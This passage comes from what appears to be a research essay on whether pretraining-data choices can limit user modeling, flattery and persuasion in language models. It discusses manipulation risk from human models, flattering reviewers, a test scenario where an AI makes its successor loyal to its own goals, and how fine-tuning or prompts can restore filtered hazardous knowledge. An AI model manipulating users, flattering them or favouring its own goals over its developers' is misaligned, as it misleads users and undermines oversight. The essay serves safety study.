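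A smaller pilot could use the DataDecide models trained with and without Reddit, which include three 1-billion-parameter models per corpus. Hackenburg's team turned models as small as 0.5 billion parameters into chatbots by training them on 100,000 conversations, and the same method should work for these models. With 4,000 people per corpus and the same assumptions, the pilot could reliably detect a difference of about two points. Removing Reddit may have a much smaller effect than that, since it is only one source of social text.

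Finding out whether user modeling causes any difference would be much harder. The trial could give models personal information about the participant in half of their conversations and test whether models trained on more social text benefit more from it. But the average benefit of personal information in Hackenburg's trials was only 0.43 points. Detecting a difference of 0.4 points in that benefit between two mixtures would take about 100,000 people per mixture. Counting factual claims would be an easier way to look for the cause. If models trained on more social text persuaded people better without making more factual claims, knowledge would be a less likely explanation.

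## Choosing training data to limit or shape these abilities

Developers have to choose a training mix long before anyone runs such a trial. One cautious choice would be to leave out data about people. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019) urged safety researchers to put more work into AI systems that don't model people. They used "human model" to mean anything a system learns about what people want, approve of or do, so the term covers user modeling.

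Their first argument is about checking a system's work. Suppose an AI system designs a city's transit network and people review the design. If the system understands transport but not people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also knows what reviewers like, the design may look good only because it suits them. Suppose 20% of the designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. The chance that an approved design is good is then:

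(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%

If the system learns to make bad designs that reviewers approve 60% of the time, the chance falls to 27%. For the same reason, a flattered user's approval is weak evidence. The man who moved his pension would probably have rated the chatbot's reply highly.

Kumar and Garrabrant's second argument is about mistakes in building the system. A faulty system can do more damage if it can predict which tricks people will miss and how they will react to pressure. They write, "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space."

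The STEM AI proposal applies the same idea to training data. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use interpretability tools to check that it wasn't reasoning about anything else. Such a model might still be very valuable, for example in working out how proteins fold. But it couldn't help researchers make other AI systems act as people want, because its training data would contain nothing about what people want. The model might also build a second system that does reason about people.

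The persuasion trials suggest a limit to what withholding human text could achieve. OpenAI's o3 showed no sign of working out a program's hidden preferences, yet it persuaded real people about as often as human persuaders did. A model that had read only science might still persuade people by making many plausible claims. The argument for withholding human text is therefore stronger for manipulation that exploits a particular person's weaknesses than for persuasion in general.

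### Oversight needs some knowledge of people

Rohin Shah, then at DeepMind, disagreed with Garrabrant in a conversation that Bensinger (2021) published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. His main objection was that avoiding human models rules out human oversight of how a system reasons. A system trained to reason in ways that its overseers accept will learn something about those overseers. Without that training, it has to find its own way of reasoning, which could be dangerous. Shah thought that oversight could make systems much safer, so giving it up might reduce safety overall.

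Garrabrant accepted that there was a trade-off but saw manipulation and bad reasoning that nobody oversees as separate risks. Far fewer researchers were working on manipulation, so more effort there seemed worthwhile. Shah doubted that any plausible route to safe AI involved very little human modeling, but favored steering AI toward work that needs little of it, such as physics and engineering, and away from sales and marketing.

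*Thoughts on Human Models* also lists difficulties with avoiding models of people. A transit network is for people, so it is hard even to describe the task of designing one without describing them. Puzzles reveal something about whoever set them, and program comments reveal what the programmer expected readers to find confusing. The post also argues that a system should model people either very well or not at all, depending on whether modeling them is a good idea. A developer who only lowers the share of social text may get the benefits of neither, because the system would still model its users but make more mistakes about them.

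### Filtering out hazardous biology

The best evidence that a filter can keep an ability out of a model comes from research on biological weapons, a very different subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents related to such weapons. The strict filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, or 8.4% of pretraining documents. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the last stage of training and put back those that looked harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

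When the filtered models had to judge each possible answer separately, they did no better than chance on questions about hazardous biology. Their scores on unrelated tests didn't fall. Even after the team fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, they stayed well behind the unfiltered model on the biology questions. Defenses added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. One failed even when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

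The filtered models could still use the missing information when the prompt contained it. They did well on 1,000 biology questions when the researchers supplied passages containing the answers. Combining the filter with a defense added after pretraining prevented this, but no combination withstood both fine-tuning and such a passage.

Filtering out toxic text has worked much less well. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data with toxic and harmful content filtered out. These models didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and a few examples in the prompt could bring back the unwanted behavior. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small number of documents, but not for tendencies, which a model can show without any particular knowledge.

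By that account, a filter should do little about flattery, which is a tendency. User modeling is harder to classify because it is an ability, like knowing biology, but no small set of documents contains it. If instructions for growing a certain virus are filtered out, a model can't easily work them out from unrelated text such as cookbooks. But filtering out relationship forums would still leave novels, court reports and angry product reviews, from which a model can learn that people hide their embarrassment.

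### How much text would have to go

Matlin and colleagues give document and token counts for 40 of their 576 bins, the 20 largest and the 20 smallest by tokens. Nine of the 20 largest consist mainly of stories, blogs, comments, essays and memoirs. The table shows what removing those nine would take out of the web pages and PDFs in Olmo 3's pretraining corpus, counting each document once:

| Kind of page | Documents | Tokens | Share of tokens |
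|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing, literature | 10.71 million | 46.6 billion | 2.2% |
| Personal blogs, entertainment and science | 16.38 million | 41.1 billion | 1.9% |
| Comment sections, games | 6.87 million | 16.0 billion | 0.8% |
| Essays, memoirs and editorials, five subjects | 54.36 million | 97.9 billion | 4.6% |
| Total | 88.32 million | 201.6 billion | 9.5% |

This cut would remove about 8% of the documents, almost as large a share as the strict biology filter did. Over a third of the lost tokens would be about science, health or finance, and the lost documents would include 11 million about money that might have helped a model warn the man with the pension. Yet the cut would remove nothing from the Social Life topic, because none of that topic's bins is among the 20 largest.

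A broader filter could remove comment sections, creative writing and pages on the Social Life topic, which Wettig and colleagues found made up 8.3%, 1.9% and 4.8% of ordinary web text. Together they account for between 10.2% and 15%, depending on how many Social Life pages are also comments or stories. At those shares, the filter would remove roughly 460 to 680 billion of the 4.51 trillion tokens of web pages in Olmo 3's training mix. It would still leave the personal blogs, question-and-answer forums, interviews and memoirs on every other topic.

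The filter would also have to be very accurate. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found usable directions for character traits within the first 0.22% of Olmo 3's pretraining. If the amount of social text is what matters, and it was spread evenly through training, a filter would have to remove more than 99.78% of it to keep the total below what the model had been trained on by then. The classifier that sorted these pages by format was about 92% accurate. If it missed 8% of the social text, 37 to 54 billion tokens would remain, about 36 times that limit. The estimate is crude, because a model that can represent a trait may still be poor at recognizing it in users. The share of social text may also matter, not just the amount, especially for small models.

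Text about what people think and feel also appears well beyond the obviously social pages. Words about mental states are about three times as common in Social Life forums as in the corpus as a whole. Even if every Social Life page used them that often, removing the topic, which makes up 4.8% of the corpus, would remove only about 14% of such words (4.8% × 3). This may be why Wettig's models lost so little on SocialIQA when trained without those pages.

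Attribution scores wouldn't give a much better list of what to delete. When contributions are weighted by the amount of text, technical documents and tutorials contributed most to Olmo 3's SocialIQA score. A developer who deleted the largest contributors might begin with 2.5 million pages of scientific and technical documentation, which would leave gossip in the training data.

### Adding text about well-behaved AI

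Adding text may do more than removing it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn how to behave from the text about AI in their training data. They pretrained models the same size as O'Brien's on four versions of a 550-billion-token corpus. One version left out most text about AI, which meant replacing 9.3% of the data. Two others added synthetic stories, articles and papers, amounting to about 1% of the data, in which an AI faces a difficult choice and either does what its developers would want or doesn't. The fourth was unchanged.

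The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers or to the AI's own goals. The table shows how often the models, before any SFT, chose the action that developers wouldn't want. The added documents covered the scenarios in the first column but not those in the second.

| Training data | Scenarios covered | New scenarios |
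|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing all examples. Many of the added documents describe an AI that considers the bad option and explains why it rejects it, and removing text can't teach a model to do that. Guessing would give 50%, so the unchanged model may have been closer to choosing at random than to behaving badly. The second column is the fairer test, because the added documents included about 2,800 for each scenario in the first.

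The difference remained after supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained on good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, against 34% for the unchanged model. Adding the documents only in the last billion tokens of training worked nearly as well as spreading ten times as many throughout. Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell from 49% to 47% when the documents were added late and to 45% when they were spread throughout training. The team trained only one model of each kind, so part of these drops could be due to chance.

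OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same documents on a model similar in size to its o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on 230,000 about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training. On Tice's scenarios, the copies ranked as expected, but with smaller differences. In tests closer to ordinary chat, the two copies trained on documents about AI mostly did about equally well, and at least as well as the third. On agentic tasks, all three had about the same average score.

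Training a model on documents about good behavior can change which answer it picks in a similar story without much changing its behavior elsewhere. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may help by making the subject more prominent to the model, and notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few. But Kumar, Eilender and Anderson changed a model's beliefs about its users with a much smaller corpus, of which such documents made up 1%, so the type of document and the choice of test may matter as much as the quantity.

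Developers could use the same method against flattery, with stories about assistants that notice what a user wants to hear and tell them the truth anyway. Tice's scenarios include some about sycophancy, but the paper doesn't report results for them separately. Given OpenAI's results, developers should test the method by examining a model's replies to real requests for advice, because a multiple-choice question about what a candid AI would do is too similar to the training stories.

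### Keeping some bad text

Removing examples of a behavior from the training data can also make a model worse at recognizing it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that filtering toxic text out of two large corpora made models less likely to write such text, but also less able to identify it. A filter for flattery could have the same side effect. That would matter for preference training, where developers often have one model judge another's replies, because a judge that can't recognize flattery may reward it.

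Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found that including some toxic text in training data makes a model's toxicity easier to remove later. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text, plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse. The share of 4chan posts ranged from zero to 25%. They then tried to reduce the finished models' toxicity by steering their activations and by other methods. The table shows how toxic the models' writing was on a scale from 0 to 100, and their loss on ordinary text, where lower is better.

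| Pretraining data | Later treatment | Toxicity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Clean | DPO | 38.9 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan | DPO | 27.5 | 2.73 |

The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained on clean data before steering and less toxic after it, and both lost about the same amount of general ability. The benefit of steering was largest when 4chan made up 10% of the training data and shrank as that share grew. With SFT, the difference between the models was small (39.3 for clean data and 37.6 for 10% 4chan).

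Li and colleagues explain this by how a model arranges what it has learned. A model has more concepts to represent than it has separate directions to put them in, so some concepts share. If the directions for two concepts, each of length 1, are v₁ and v₂, pushing the activations by α along the first also moves them along the second:

side effect = α × (v₁ · v₂)

A push of 10 away from toxicity also moves the other concept by 8 when v₁ · v₂ = 0.8, but by only 3 when v₁ · v₂ = 0.3. In a tiny artificial model, a rare pattern overlapped less with other patterns when the training data included more examples of it. The 4chan posts probably reduced toxicity's overlap with other concepts in the same way, since simple classifiers detected toxicity more accurately inside the model trained on those posts.

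In a similarly surprising result from Tice, the model that had read about badly behaved AI chose the bad action less often after SFT and DPO than the model trained on unchanged data. But in other versions, where the bad examples came late in training, the harm lasted. Adding bad text in the hope of removing its effects later is therefore risky, and the risk depends on when the text is added.

Flattery may be harder than toxicity for a model to learn to recognize, because it often uses the same words as deserved praise, while abuse on 4chan is easy to tell apart from ordinary writing. For example, "Your plan is sound" is flattery only if the plan isn't sound. More examples of flattery in the training data would help a model separate the two only if the surrounding text showed which plans later failed, and most threads don't. Without that information, the added examples could teach the model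 that praise is normal.

### Comparing four options

A developer who wants less flattery or less user modeling can change the training data in at least four ways. The effects in this table are judgments from the evidence so far, because no experiment has compared all four.

| Option | Likely effect on user modeling | Likely effect on flattery | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove social text | Small, unless nearly all of it goes | Small | Takes useful text with it |
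| Add counter-examples | Changes assumptions about users more than skill | Possibly large in similar situations | May not carry over to real use |
| Label text during training | Could weaken inference | Could make it easier to control | Labels need reliable judgments |
| Curate SFT data | Small | Best supported by experiments | Can fix one kind and miss others |

Labeling keeps all the text but marks what kind it is. Li and colleagues compared their method with two versions of labeling, in which every training text carried either a toxicity score or a sentence stating whether it was toxic. The labels gave some control over toxicity, but it was unreliable. When the team prompted the models with the label for harmless text, toxicity on one set of prompts fell from 41.4 to 22.0 and 19.0 for the two versions. On another set, it fell only from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1.

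Automatic tools can score toxicity from the words alone. To label flattery, a tool would have to judge whether each compliment was deserved, and if it missed subtle flattery, the model would learn to treat that flattery as candor. The content of the label matters too. In the artificial-grammar experiment by Higuchi and colleagues, models that saw detailed labels during training were much worse at identifying a hidden grammar from a few words. If developers labeled each text with its author's age, mood or politics, the model might get less practice at inferring those traits. This is probably the most interesting untested way to limit user modeling, since it removes no text. But a label such as "supportive reply" could reduce flattery without affecting the model's ability to infer traits.

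Curating the SFT data is the best first step against flattery. Advice that validates the user increased most at that stage, and Ibrahim and colleagues changed models' error rates by altering only the tone of the replies. Preference pairs need the same care, because they can increase capitulation even when they contain no visible flattery. Scores like those of Yang and colleagues could help in choosing which datasets to test first.

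Another reason to start with SFT is that it takes less compute. Each of Tice's pretraining runs took about 20,000 GPU-hours and used 550 billion tokens, while SFT used about 4 billion. If both take the same compute per token, a developer could test over 130 SFT sets with the compute needed for one pretraining run. Developers could then change pretraining only for problems that SFT can't fix.

None of the four options has been shown to make a model less persuasive. If models persuade people mainly through factual claims, the most effective text to remove would be encyclopedias, news and academic papers, but few people would want a model trained without them. A developer can more easily avoid adding persuasiveness in later training stages, by not rewarding the model for changing people's minds.

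### Relearning what a filter removed

Filtering data at the start of training also does little if later stages restore the ability. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very much fine-tuning. They think an attacker's main obstacle would be finding good data, since the biology dataset and its tests cost over $200,000 to make. Someone who wanted to restore a model's social skills would not face that obstacle, because forum posts and novels are easy to find.

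Developers would probably restore some of those skills by accident. Olmo 3's SFT data includes real conversations with chatbots, in which users explain what they want, complain and change their minds. Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues changed how a model used an author's history with less than a billion tokens of human text. Their model had already been trained on a great deal of human text. A model without that training would need more, but probably far less than a full pretraining corpus.

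Information in the prompt can also make up for what was filtered out of the training data. A passage about biology can supply a missing fact. A passage about someone's feelings doesn't teach the model to infer feelings, but it can make that skill unnecessary. In a small number of games, o3 persuaded people far more often when it could see what they wanted and knew. A company could therefore filter its training data carefully and then undo much of the benefit by putting a detailed profile of each user in the prompt. Limits on what a chatbot remembers about its users, or receives from other companies, may do more to prevent tailored persuasion than any change in pretraining.

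### What tutoring, support and care would lose

Suppose a pupil writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. A tutor that only checks answers will correct this to 5/6, but a better tutor will see that the pupil added the numerators and denominators separately, and will explain why that fails. Inferring what the pupil believes is user modeling. A tutor that couldn't do this could only repeat the general rule, which might not correct the misunderstanding.

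Customer support depends on similar inferences. Someone who writes "I already did that" may have done it wrong or may be tired of being asked, and each case needs a different reply. People who need care often hint at what is wrong. A man who asks for quick dinners for one, and mentions that he still buys too much food, may have lost his wife recently. When Matlin and colleagues made Olmo 3 unlearn text about social life, understanding hints and faux pas were among the skills that declined most. A filter strong enough to limit user modeling could therefore do the most harm where users need tact.

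Making a chatbot worse at modeling its users might not even make it more candid. To warn the man with the pension effectively, a chatbot has to infer that he is proud of his year of study and likely to dismiss a lecture on the basics. A chatbot that failed to infer this might still praise his plan, because praise was its default. When Cheng and colleagues weakened a model's assumption that users wanted emotional support, its replies became less validating. Changing what a model assumes about users, and how it uses its inferences, can therefore reduce flattery while leaving it able to model users.

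Withholding social text makes more sense for systems that rarely deal with people. A model that checks proofs or designs computer chips has little need to know when an engineer feels insecure, so its developers could leave out most comment sections and fiction with little loss. Shah, who otherwise opposed Garrabrant's approach, also favored directing AI toward such work. Developers should still test what the model infers about the people who write its instructions, because it can learn about people from code and mathematics, which are also written for readers.
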